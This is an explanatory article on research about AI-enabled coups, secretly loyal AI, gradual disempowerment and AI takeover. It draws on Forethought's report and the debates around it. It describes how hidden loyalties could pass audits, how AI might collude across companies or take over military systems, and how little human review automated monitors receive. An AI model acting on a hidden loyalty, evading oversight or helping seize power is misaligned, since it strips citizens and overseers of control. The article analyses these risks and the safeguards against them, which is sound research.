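# AI-enabled coups and the race for national advantage: the case made by Forethought and others

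## What is an AI-enabled coup, and why do some researchers fear one?

A coup is a seizure of state power by a small group that overturns the existing legal order. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, mostly outside mature democracies. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes state power by using advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to do work that would otherwise have required the help of many people. The idea is a forecast, and the researchers who set it out in 2024 and 2025 had in mind AI well beyond anything that existed at the time.

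The forecast rests on the premise that rulers today need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, applies this even to dictators, who cannot fight, administer or produce much without personnel. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the same premise in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that a totalitarian state still has to staff its security apparatus with people, which restrains it in two ways. The government cannot treat its police and soldiers, or the population they come from, too badly, since they might overthrow it or stand by while someone else does. A unit or a single officer may also refuse an order. Democracies rely on their citizens for taxes, labour and a great deal of voluntary compliance with the law.

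If AI systems can do these jobs and will obey whoever gives the orders, the refusals stop. This would also matter after a coup, when the new regime has to keep the country running. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, the report's first author, gives the example of Ghana, where officers who had taken power met such widespread dissatisfaction that they eventually handed it back to a more democratic government. Officers with sufficiently capable AI might instead replace the people who would not cooperate.

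Oil states offer a partial test of the premise. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and both Forethought and Kulveit's group use them as a precedent for states funded by the profits of AI. But oil states still need human police and soldiers, so their example doesn't show what would happen if governments depended less on their citizens in every way, not just for taxes.

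The premise also needs a qualification, because coup leaders have never needed most of the army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as a problem of expectations. Soldiers do not want to kill one another, and they want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for instance by capturing the radio station and announcing victory, or by telling a meeting of generals that everyone present has agreed and expecting that nobody will object. A tenth of the army may be enough if each of the remaining soldiers believes that the others have accepted the coup. So the human check depends partly on each soldier's belief that the others will stay loyal. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that this belief is so strong in the United States that a plotter could hardly raise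 the idea of a coup.

### Four outcomes

The outcomes these researchers fear differ in who ends up with power and whether anyone meant to take it. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group deliberately takes control of the state. In backsliding, a head of state deliberately gains power by working within the political system to remove the checks on the office. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power to pursue their own goals. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any person or AI system plotting to take power. People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI has replaced them there, and control gradually shifts to AI systems and institutions that no longer depend on people.

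The boundary between democratic backsliding and a coup is not sharp. Backsliding can end in what political scientists call an executive coup, the point at which a head of state has removed the last effective check on their power. If AI made that possible, it also counts as an AI-enabled coup. That point can be hard to date. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for some 40 years when Hugo Chávez took office with a mandate for reform. Nearly all the checks on presidential power disappeared over the next 10 or 20 years, and no single day marks the end of democracy there.

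Power concentration is a broader term for any process by which a few people gain control over decisions that many used to influence, with or without a coup. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve the word "extreme" for cases where AI gives an actor enough power to severely disempower most people in a way that nobody can later contest or reverse. This definition excludes a coup that collapses within a week, but it might include a company that gains unbreakable control of a country's economy without violence.

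### Who made the case, and when

The main texts appeared within five months. On 3 December 2024, Forethought released *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* by Rose Hadshar and Davidson. They considered whether Western countries should merge their competing efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across nearly all mental work. They thought the answer was very unclear, but their best guess was that a merger would do net harm because it would concentrate power.

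Much of that note concerns China. In an AI race between the United States and China, each country hurries to build the most capable AI first, for fear that the other will gain a decisive economic or military advantage. Rushing leaves less time to make the systems safe. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the larger the American lead, the less reason the United States has to rush.

In January 2025, Kulveit and five co-authors published a version of the argument in which nobody deliberately seizes power. They were from Charles University in Prague, the University of Toronto, the Mila institute in Montreal and several smaller organisations. The report on coups, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, came out on 15 April.

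Davidson had by then founded Forethought with Max Dalton, William MacAskill and Amrit Sidhu-Brar to study how the world might get through a transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all mental work. Forethought is a non-profit company funded by private donations. Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research for the report while they worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation whose views the report does not claim to represent. Davidson credits Carl Shulman, another researcher, with having already talked about the worry for some years.

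Agreement among these writers is weak evidence that they are right, because they belong to a small circle. The report thanks Shulman and MacAskill for comments, and Stead and Hobbs thank Hadshar for hers. Kulveit's group built on the same premise, which is somewhat stronger evidence because they were asking a different question and drew on older scholarship about taxation and the growth of states.

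### What the report covers and what it assumes

Forethought limits the report to AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. Such AI would also do physical work, through robots that could fully replace soldiers and labourers. Forethought spends little time arguing that this technology is coming. Many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years, and Forethought considered that enough reason to work out the consequences.

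The number of AI systems matters as well as their skill. Forethought estimates that if AI systems used computation as efficiently as the human brain, a single AI project could run between one and ten billion of them by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. The estimate is rough, and elsewhere the report puts the number of copies at "millions or billions". Even millions would be a workforce larger than most armies, and they could all report to a single office.

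The most likely plotters already have authority over the AI or the armed forces. Forethought names the leaders of frontier AI projects (the companies or government programmes that build the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials. They might use an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, or AI capabilities that nobody else can access.

Forethought also says that its analysis does not depend on strong assumptions about three matters. One is the number of leading AI projects. The risk is much higher if a single project is alone at the frontier, but it would still be serious with several projects of similar strength, because an executive or a senior official could exploit a position inside one of them.

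AI could help someone seize an autocracy as well as a democracy, since autocrats also rely on people who may refuse to cooperate. Davidson's example is the Chinese Communist Party, which does not have absolute control of China because many in the military would disobey a truly terrible order and the party has to keep the workforce reasonably content. A leader with obedient AI could do without both groups and most of the party, which gives senior party members their own reason to resist. Although Forethought's account of the danger applies to both kinds of government, its proposed safeguards are specific to democracies.

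The boldest of the three claims is that AI could enable a coup whether or not developers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. If they solve it, they can align AI with one person's wishes as easily as with the public good, and that person can use it to stage a coup. If they fail without noticing, a plotter might still use AI that only appears loyal and might hold power for a while, but the coup could end in an AI takeover. The argument is much weaker if AI is plainly misaligned because, as Forethought notes in a parenthesis, people are then less likely to entrust a coup to it.

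Forethought also worries about what would follow a coup. A ruler who no longer needed human supporters could discard them and act without restraint from allies. AI systems could preserve that ruler's aims indefinitely, whereas dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died. If the coup happened in the country that led the world in AI, the coup's leaders might go on to dominate other countries.

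### Is a human coup as grave a danger as an AI takeover?

In *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that announced the report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. They compare two scenarios in which humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. In the first, the AI is misaligned and wants power for itself. In the second, a small group controls the AI, and it seizes power for them. The weapons, the hacking and the automated army could be the same in both.

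Davidson has given reasons to find a coup by humans using AI more plausible than a takeover by AI itself. In the usual account of AI takeover, a hidden agenda arises unintentionally in training. A human plotter would insert one on purpose and work to make sure that tests missed it. Davidson argued to 80,000 Hours that anyone who thinks a hidden agenda could arise by accident should find it even more plausible that someone could create one deliberately. A human plotter can also win an election or sign a procurement contract, which an AI system cannot. However, misaligned AI systems might collude across companies more easily, because if two companies both try to align their AI and one fails, the other has probably failed too. There is much less reason to expect AI that is secretly loyal to one company's chief executive to have accomplices at a rival.

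Davidson thinks few people had worked on AI-enabled coups because most researchers who took superhuman AI seriously expected alignment to be very hard, so they thought AI takeover was more likely than a coup. They also thought AI takeover would be worse, since even a selfish human ruler might leave room for a good future. Another reason he gives is that talk of human plotters could easily turn into accusations against particular people. By August 2025, he ranked coups second to AI takeover in importance but thought an additional person's work would do more good on coups. This was his view at the time, as recorded by AXRP, and it depends on other judgements about likelihood.

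*AI-enabled coups* met resistance on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. Its authors had suggested there that work on coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One commenter replied that if a human takeover ended the race between developers, and so prevented an AI takeover, it might be the best thing that could happen. If an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover a tenth of it, a human takeover that rules out an AI one is better in expectation whenever the probability of an AI takeover would otherwise be above 10 per cent. Plenty of people in the field put it higher than that.

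Finnveden, who co-wrote the report and now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that a person who attempts a coup with AI makes it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI and cannot readily use people to control it, because most people oppose the plan. If the AI still hands power back to the plotter, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. The relevant *p* is therefore the probability of AI takeover in worlds where a plotter's AI would stay obedient, which should be low. Successful human coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

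This seems a good answer to the commenter, but it makes the original ranking harder to interpret. If coup attempts can lead to AI takeover, some of the harm that people expect from AI takeover should be attributed to coups, and the two dangers are no longer separate items to rank. Davidson accepts the connection. He told AXRP that a president who stages a coup with AI that only seems aligned is laying the groundwork for AI takeover.

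Finnveden also conceded that once a coup had succeeded, the remaining risk of AI takeover would probably be much lower. Another participant doubted this, arguing that the international race would go on and that misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place for as long as one was useful. Finnveden agreed that a very tight race would defeat part of his argument, and that it was partly a matter of definition whether a coup counted as a human takeover if the AI was bound to discard the ruler.

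Much of the practical work would help against both human plotters and misaligned AI, including audits for hidden goals and security against tampering with a model. The effect of a centralised project, a single national or allied programme in place of several competing ones, is less clear. One commenter in the thread guessed that it would make a human takeover more likely and a disaster from misaligned AI less likely.

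## How could a few people use AI to seize a state?

Forethought describes three conditions under which AI could replace the many people whose help a plotter needs today. Under singular loyalty, a leader openly replaces soldiers, officials or engineers with AI that obeys only the leader. Under secret loyalty, AI appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Under exclusive access, a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons research. Loyal AI would be of limited use to a plotter until governments and armies relied on it.

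Each condition makes the others easier to bring about. A chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI has no engineers left to notice if that AI builds a secret loyalty into its successors. Exclusive access to the best research AI would leave outside auditors poorly equipped to find that loyalty. A head of state with better strategic advice than anyone else could use it to get obedient AI into the armed forces. Because companies increasingly use AI to check AI, secretly loyal systems could hide what their master does with exclusive access.

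### The size of the workforce

Forethought estimates the size of the AI workforce from computing power. It cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company in 2030 will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, these would perform roughly 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Dividing the company's total by the brain's gives between 1 million and 10 billion AI copies, each thinking at about human speed.

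An AI copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American worker works about 1,800. Each copy therefore supplies the hours of nearly five people, and all the copies together are equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion workers. Forethought thinks the upper end of that range is more likely, with 1 to 10 billion copies equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers.

All this depends on AI being as efficient as the brain. If it needed a thousand times as much computation to match a human expert, the workforce would be a thousand times smaller. The company would also have to spend all its computing power on running copies, with none left for training new models. Even so, 5 million workers would be a quarter of the world's research and development workforce, which Forethought puts at around 20 million. For comparison, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues,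 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, or 3 per cent of the lowest estimate for 2030. People still set those agents' general direction.

### Can a leader do without subordinates?

Forethought expects public scrutiny to push developers to make government and military AI follow the law, so it does not expect slavish loyalty by default. The danger is in cases where nobody has settled how the AI should behave. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. In another, a company trains AI systems that work as engineers to carry out any lawful instruction. Planting a secret loyalty in an AI system may be legal, so they would do it if told to. Leaders also have ordinary reasons to want obedient staff, even if they never think of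 seizing power.

Political scientists have long studied how rulers who fear betrayal tend to appoint loyal mediocrities, because able subordinates are also the best placed to stage a coup. The state is badly run as a result. AI might let a ruler have both loyalty and competence. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier doubt that this will work. Somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge such technical work. A dictator who automates the state therefore comes to depend on a small group of engineers, who could decide which threats the ruler sees or delay a warning while a rival marches on the capital.

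Russia seems to have recognised how much it needs IT specialists. When they began to leave in 2022, the government offered tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages. Most autocracies will also have to rent advanced AI from abroad, and the supplier's government can cut them off. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

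This objection holds only while AI needs human engineers. Gunitsky assumes it will need them for the foreseeable future, whereas Forethought is concerned with AI good enough to replace the engineers too. Even before then, a coup that needs the consent of a few dozen engineers is easier to organise than one that needs several battalions. The engineers, or the executive who employs them, could also be the plotters. Dependence on American suppliers restrains a Gulf monarch much more than an American president.

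A leader might also keep human officials and use AI to watch them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, fears that autocrats will root out officials who stall, leak or refuse to cooperate. But Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, argues that the henchmen who act on the information can still shirk or defect. China's experience partly supports both views. Gunitsky describes a system there that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials being watched then put pressure on local governments, which began to roll the system back in 2019. Still, surveillance may be enough for democratic backsliding, since a leader who can identify and dismiss the most reluctant officials need not replace them all.

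### Loyalties that nobody discloses

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, the principal, might be a hostile state, a company executive or someone else with power. They mainly argue that technical researchers should prioritise defending against secret loyalties. Public scrutiny and market pressure might restrain a company whose AI openly favours its owner, but they cannot do so if nobody knows about the loyalty. Researchers have already shown that a model can have a hidden objective and still pass some of the tests meant to reveal one, though these models are proofs of concept and a long way from being able to bring a principal to power.

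Secretly loyal AI should be easier to defend against than AI that has become misaligned by accident. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), Banerjee gives five reasons, most of which follow from a secret loyalty having a human culprit. The culprit has to tell an AI system what to do, so defenders can monitor people's instructions, which are easier to understand than the work of a superhuman AI. There are also few plausible principals, meaning those the AI might secretly serve. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones among technical insiders, so testers could check how a model treats each of them.

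Rival companies' models are unlikely to share the loyalty, so they could check the suspect model's work. Once defenders catch a culprit, they can lock that person out and retrain the model, whereas accidental misalignment may recur after retraining. More speculatively, defenders who reproduce the culprit's method might learn to recognise the traces it leaves.

These advantages are much weaker when the culprit runs the company. A chief executive may control the monitoring, and there may be nobody who can lock them out. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others, which would leave no equal to check its models. Nor is Banerjee confident that companies have the necessary monitoring in place. The argument that defence is easier is therefore strongest when the culprit is a rogue employee or a foreign agent at one of several evenly matched companies.

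### Automation and control at Anthropic

The secret-loyalty scenario depends on AI doing most AI development, and much of this has already happened at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues report that the company's model, Claude, writes more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic adopts. The share of AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and staff review about 50 of them.

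With so little human review, fewer people are in a position to notice tampering. Pistillo and colleagues worry about misaligned AI, but a human plotter would benefit from the same gap. The figures do not show that Claude would obey an executive's private order to help with a coup, or that anyone has given one. Anthropic also still needs its staff. Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, and people still choose the general direction of research and approve consequential decisions. Even employees who no longer write code can refuse to approve a model's release.

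Voting control of Anthropic is also highly concentrated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the arrangement in the company's October 2026 filing to go public. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. They keep that vote even if they give away most of their other shares, as they have pledged to do. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company.

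Nobody can use this share of the votes alone. If most of the founders cannot agree, it is divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. A separate trust, whose power has no end date, elects a majority of the board. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them, which makes the employees' consent one of the remaining checks. The filing shows that outside investors could not stop a united group of founders, but voting control is different from control of the AI. Whether a founder could privately use a model without safeguards depends on the company's internal security.

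### Routes to power

Forethought describes four routes through military AI. The simplest is a flawed command structure, in which the armed forces deploy robots that put one person's orders above the law. Alternatively, AI with a secret loyalty might pass the army's tests and later act on that loyalty. A plotter with exclusive access to superior hacking ability might take over the state's military systems, especially if one company's AI had designed most of them and they shared the same weaknesses. In the fourth route, which does not require the army to automate, a small group uses AI and robots to build its own force in secret. Until now this has been close to impossible because it took so many people. As in past coups, the plotters might need only part of the country's military strength.

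AI could also help with more familiar kinds of coups and democratic backsliding. Governments rarely use some of their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a head of state could enforce neglected laws against opponents and put far more people under surveillance. Loyal AI could replace officials in bodies that restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. Exclusive access to superhuman political advice might help a leader win elections by large margins or find loopholes in the constitution, although Forethought is unsure how far AI will surpass people at this. In a military coup, AI might help plotters make it seem that they have already won. Job losses and other upheaval caused by AI could make coups more likely even if the plotters did not use AI.

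The military routes look harder to someone who has worked with military equipment. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) is about AI takeover, but several of its points also apply to human plotters. The United States has more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. People operate its aircraft, warships and tanks, most of which are physically secure and have no connection to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He judges that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

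The military also changes slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Hacking, secret loyalties and flawed command structures are of little use to a plotter while people still fly the helicopters. Steckler also expects physical bottlenecks to take a long time to clear. That would make a secret build-up of force harder, since human plotters need factories and materials as much as a rogue AI does. Forethought expects military rivalry to speed up automation, so it and Steckler disagree mainly about how long these obstacles will last.

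Other parts of the argument do not apply to people seizing power. Steckler thinks an AI takeover is improbable because it requires several unlikely things: AI must want power, be able to defeat or deter an army, and find people careless enough to let it. But plenty of people want power, and a president does not have to rely on carelessness, because a commander-in-chief can openly push for military automation. One of Steckler's three paths for rogue AI is to convince the armed forces not to fight, which is how many ordinary military coups succeed. None of these obstacles would stop democratic backsliding either, since it needs no new weapons. In the near future, political routes to seizing a state therefore look more plausible than using an army of robots.

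### Safeguards inside AI companies

Developers train an AI system using a model spec, a document that states how the system should behave. Forethought wants these documents to require that AI follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or build a secret loyalty into an AI system. The ban on secret loyalties has to be explicit because the law may not cover them. But the ban could obstruct honest work, since researchers who develop audits need models with hidden objectives to practise on. One solution would be for AI to help with ambiguous requests but log them for careful review. Another would be to require approval from several people, with stricter rules for projects that use a lot of computing power.

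Somebody must also decide what an unclear rule means. If AI follows the unstated intentions of the people who wrote the spec, they gain hidden power. If AI defers entirely to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If AI relies on its own reading of the text, a plotter may find a loophole. Forethought does not choose among these options, but recommends testing both models and specs against a huge range of unusual cases, including absurd ones.

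A good spec gives no protection if someone has trained a model only to appear to follow it, so Forethought wants independent auditors to search for hidden objectives. They would have access to the model's internals, its training data and ideally the code and records from its development. Auditing is not yet reliable. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Auditors with fuller access might do better, but they would also be auditing more capable AI.

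Security measures must also apply to senior executives, because they may hold or demand the permissions a plotter would need. Forethought suggests that different teams control different stages of development, that several people review all the code, and that nobody be able to use a model without safeguards unless others approve. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that staff could detect later changes. A test team would then try to defeat all these measures together. Human teams should keep separate control of each stage even when AI could do all the work. This would slow a company in a race, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that each remaining human step holds the company back more as it automates more of the process.

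A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to abolish the safeguards. Forethought accepts this but thinks safeguards would still reduce the risk substantially. A leader cannot remove some of them alone, because a government needs its supplier's agreement to change the terms of service, and a chief executive has no power to abolish government oversight. Removing other measures would harm people with enough power to resist. Leaders will also struggle to find an excuse for dropping a measure that barely slows research. Finally, many potential plotters may be opportunists who would take power if they happened to have the means but would not work to acquire them.

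Forethought makes no claim and offers no evidence about how common opportunists are among leaders. Venezuela's presidents removed the checks on their power over many years, so some leaders are clearly more patient than opportunists. Against a patient leader, safeguards mostly delay the attempt and make it more visible, which helps only if someone outside the leader's control can still respond. Forethought also argues that even powerful people should want safeguards while they do not know who will be in a position to seize power. This is a reason to adopt safeguards early, because a leader who is already close to being able to seize power has less to fear from someone else's coup.

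## Could people lose power without anyone seizing it?

Audits for hidden loyalties protect a society against anyone planning a coup. In *Position*, the conference version of their paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how institutions could gradually stop needing the people they serve, a danger such audits would miss because it involves no plotter.

### How control could slip away

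People influence economies, cultures and states partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people's interests to some extent because they cannot work without people, which is an implicit form of alignment. An employer short of skilled staff has to offer decent pay. A government funded by taxes gains when its citizens are healthy and educated. Cultures depend on people too, since a set of beliefs that made its followers starve or stop working would soon have few followers.

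AI then becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people. A company that keeps its human staff has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, so it loses customers and investors. A government whose officials make every decision themselves acts more slowly than a rival that leaves decisions to AI. Executives and ministers may regret the change, but competition pushes them to go along with it. As people become less necessary, the implicit alignment weakens.

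People would then have to rely more on explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, while those controls were also weakening. People who have lost their wages have less influence as consumers, and voters may get most of their news and advice from AI systems that companies or governments control. AI would also make institutions better at pursuing aims that already conflict with people's interests, such as keeping them scrolling for as long as possible.

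Normally each system can correct the others. A state can tax companies and give the money to people without jobs, and public opinion can force a state to act. The argument's last step is that these corrections fail because AI has made people less necessary in all of them at once. Companies that profit from replacing people also have more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics keep answering a problem in one system by pointing to another. If he says people will lose economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute wealth. If he says the state will have less reason to do so, they appeal to culture and democratic institutions. Kulveit finds each reply reasonable on its own, but each relies on a system that is also coming to need people less.

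The early steps of the argument have better evidence than the last one. Employers have replaced workers with cheaper machines for centuries, and the history of taxation partly supports the idea that states look after the people they need. But nobody has seen an economy, a culture and a state all drift away from human interests at the same time, and the claim that this drift would be irreversible rests on reasoning alone. Davidson has asked why the three systems, if they start out working fairly well, would not correct one another. The argument holds only if the effect of all three depending less on people outweighs those corrections, and no one has measured either.

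### A government that no longer needs wages

An example with invented figures shows how a state's incentives could change. A government collects 1,000 billion a year, with 900 billion from taxes on wages and 100 billion from taxes on AI companies' profits. Years later it still collects 1,000 billion, but 100 billion comes from wages and 900 billion from AI profits. Both times, ministers are considering the same two policies. A health and training programme would cost 20 billion and raise wages by 5 per cent. A law giving data centres priority over towns for water and electricity would raise AI profits by 2 per cent but provoke strikes that cut wages by 3 per cent. Tax receipts rise and fall in proportion to wages and profits.

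| Effect on the budget, in billions (invented figures) | Wages supply 90% of revenue | AI profits supply 90% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Health and training programme | +25 | −15 |
| Priority for data centres | −25 | +15 |

The health programme brings in 45 billion of extra tax under the first budget, which more than covers its cost. Under the second, it brings in only 5 billion, so the government loses money on it. The strikes cost the earlier government 27 billion but the later one only 3 billion. The later government gains 18 billion from the AI companies, so it makes money overall on the policy that hurts its citizens.

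This calculation leaves out voting. Ministers who want to be re-elected might fund the programme anyway, and if AI had made the country much richer, they could easily afford it. But they would do so for votes or out of conscience, without the financial reason earlier governments had.

Oil-rich states tend to neglect or exploit their citizens, a pattern known as the resource curse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that oil provides roughly 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the state as its personal wealth. Norway remains a healthy democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived. If so, other established democracies might cope with AI money too. But Norway may instead have escaped the curse because it depends on oil much less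 than the others do. Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually, so if the second explanation is right, Norway's example gives little reason to think other democracies would cope. These few countries don't provide enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Pensioners and unemployed people are a problem for the simplest version of the argument. They produce little that can be taxed, yet democracies let them vote and broadly look after their interests. Hadshar agrees that values matter here but doubts they are a robust protection, since most people live outside democracies and AI could change what people believe very quickly. Pensioners also live in countries that still need workers, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if nobody worked.

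### Would leaders lose power too?

Kulveit's group predicts that humanity will be permanently disempowered, including presidents and chief executives. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson accepts that most people could lose power in the way the group describes, but disputes that everyone would. He argues that if AI replaces all workers, income will go to the people who own the AI and other capital. They could let AI invest for them without giving it any property. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. The result would be extreme inequality between people, but some people would still be in charge. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, in a world that has solved alignment, is about ten times less likely than extreme power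 concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

He also doubts that rivalry is strong enough to push out the people at the top. By his count, a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the states that matter most. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming.

Kulveit replied that formal ownership and high office do not guarantee real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to be loyal to the institution, whose nominal head often serves it more than controls it. Anthropic's share structure also separates ownership from control, but in that case other people hold the power, as Davidson would predict.

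The king is also an awkward example because English monarchs lost power to opponents who used force, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift. Charles I was beheaded and James II lost his throne after they defied Parliament. Davidson also asked why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. One possible answer, suggested by the tax example, is that officials would give AI targets that reflect what the state needs, such as revenue and security. But nobody has shown that those targets would take priority over the official purposes.

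One of Kulveit's co-authors gave a different reason why leaders might lose control. Leaders could knowingly trade away future control for present benefits, for instance by taking a century of wealth and power and letting their AI act without restriction afterwards. Leaders who refused such bargains might fall behind those who accepted them. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

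Davidson finds the argument more plausible if developers only partly solve alignment. AI might then have no wish to seize power but still serve people's interests poorly, and competition would push companies and governments to use it anyway. He suspects that this state would not last, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and those systems would either solve it or be too misaligned to help. The co-author expects competition to interfere, because making AI safe may reduce its performance so much that companies leave out a fix they already have. Whether leaders keep power may therefore depend on how much alignment reduces performance.

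### Elections that no longer decide much

Hadshar describes a case between a coup and the disempowerment of everyone. In a country like the United States, elections continue and nobody loses the right to vote. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so every candidate approves of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else sees and believes.

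In this case, people lose their influence because nobody needs their work, as Kulveit's group argues. A few people end up ruling, as Forethought fears, but no one has to storm a building or cancel an election. Hadshar accepts that the line between cases where people end up in charge and cases where AI does is somewhat arbitrary, and draws it mainly to keep the subject manageable.

Kulveit says that a gradual loss of influence also raises the risk of a coup, and Hadshar thinks that seizures of power may often come at the end of a long, messy process. By that point, strikes and unrest might no longer deter a president from cancelling an election, and the institutions that today's safeguards protect might no longer matter much. For this reason, Hadshar gives more weight than Davidson does to wealth and to people's ability to understand what is happening, though both take coups seriously.

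Redistribution would not remove the danger. Hadshar expects governments to share out some of the wealth, but people who live on government payments, unlike workers, cannot strike if the government mistreats them. In 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar calls the economic routes to concentrated power quite speculative. AI may be less capable than expected, commercial competition may keep good models widely available, or ordinary regulation might be enough to prevent such concentration.

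### Would people notice and resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit's group counts the feedback that would speed up disempowerment but ignores the feedback that would slow it down, such as resistance from people who feel threatened by a technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike over its use. Jedlička also expects the effects to differ between countries. The European Union's protections for workers, for example, might soften the shock there.

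These cases make a quiet decline less likely, but they do not show that resistance succeeds. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters could strike because the studios still needed them. Differences between countries also help less if the countries that protect their workers fall behind, as Kulveit's group would expect.

Almost everyone has a reason to oppose extreme concentration of power, but Hadshar thinks they might still fail to stop it. Events may move too fast. People may be more worried about a war, their incomes or whether AI systems deserve rights. Even wealthy and well-connected people may struggle to tell ordinary lobbying from a change that will shut them out for good, and some of them may be making too much money to object.

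Davidson is more hopeful, because a gradual process leaves time to understand the problem and respond, whereas a coup may be over before anyone can react. Hadshar also sees a possible opportunity if AI replaces office work before manual work, because manual workers could become more valuable for a while and people could use that leverage to strengthen their institutions.

Davidson thinks that many of the problems with overseeing the state could be fixed if everyone had an AI assistant that represented their political interests. Kulveit objects that these assistants will come from powerful companies or governments, and that weaker AI will already have changed those institutions by the time superhuman assistants exist. Hadshar adds that the powerful will probably have much better assistants than the public, and that a company's AI might subtly favour the company.

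Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is always a loss, since well-aligned AI might govern more competently and less selfishly than people do. The point is fair, but it is less reassuring if people could never take the decisions back.

There is some evidence that AI is already changing the balance between rulers and citizens. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, introduce a collection of essays for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They report that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They attribute much of the rise to AI, which lets security forces search messages, bank records and drone footage cheaply.

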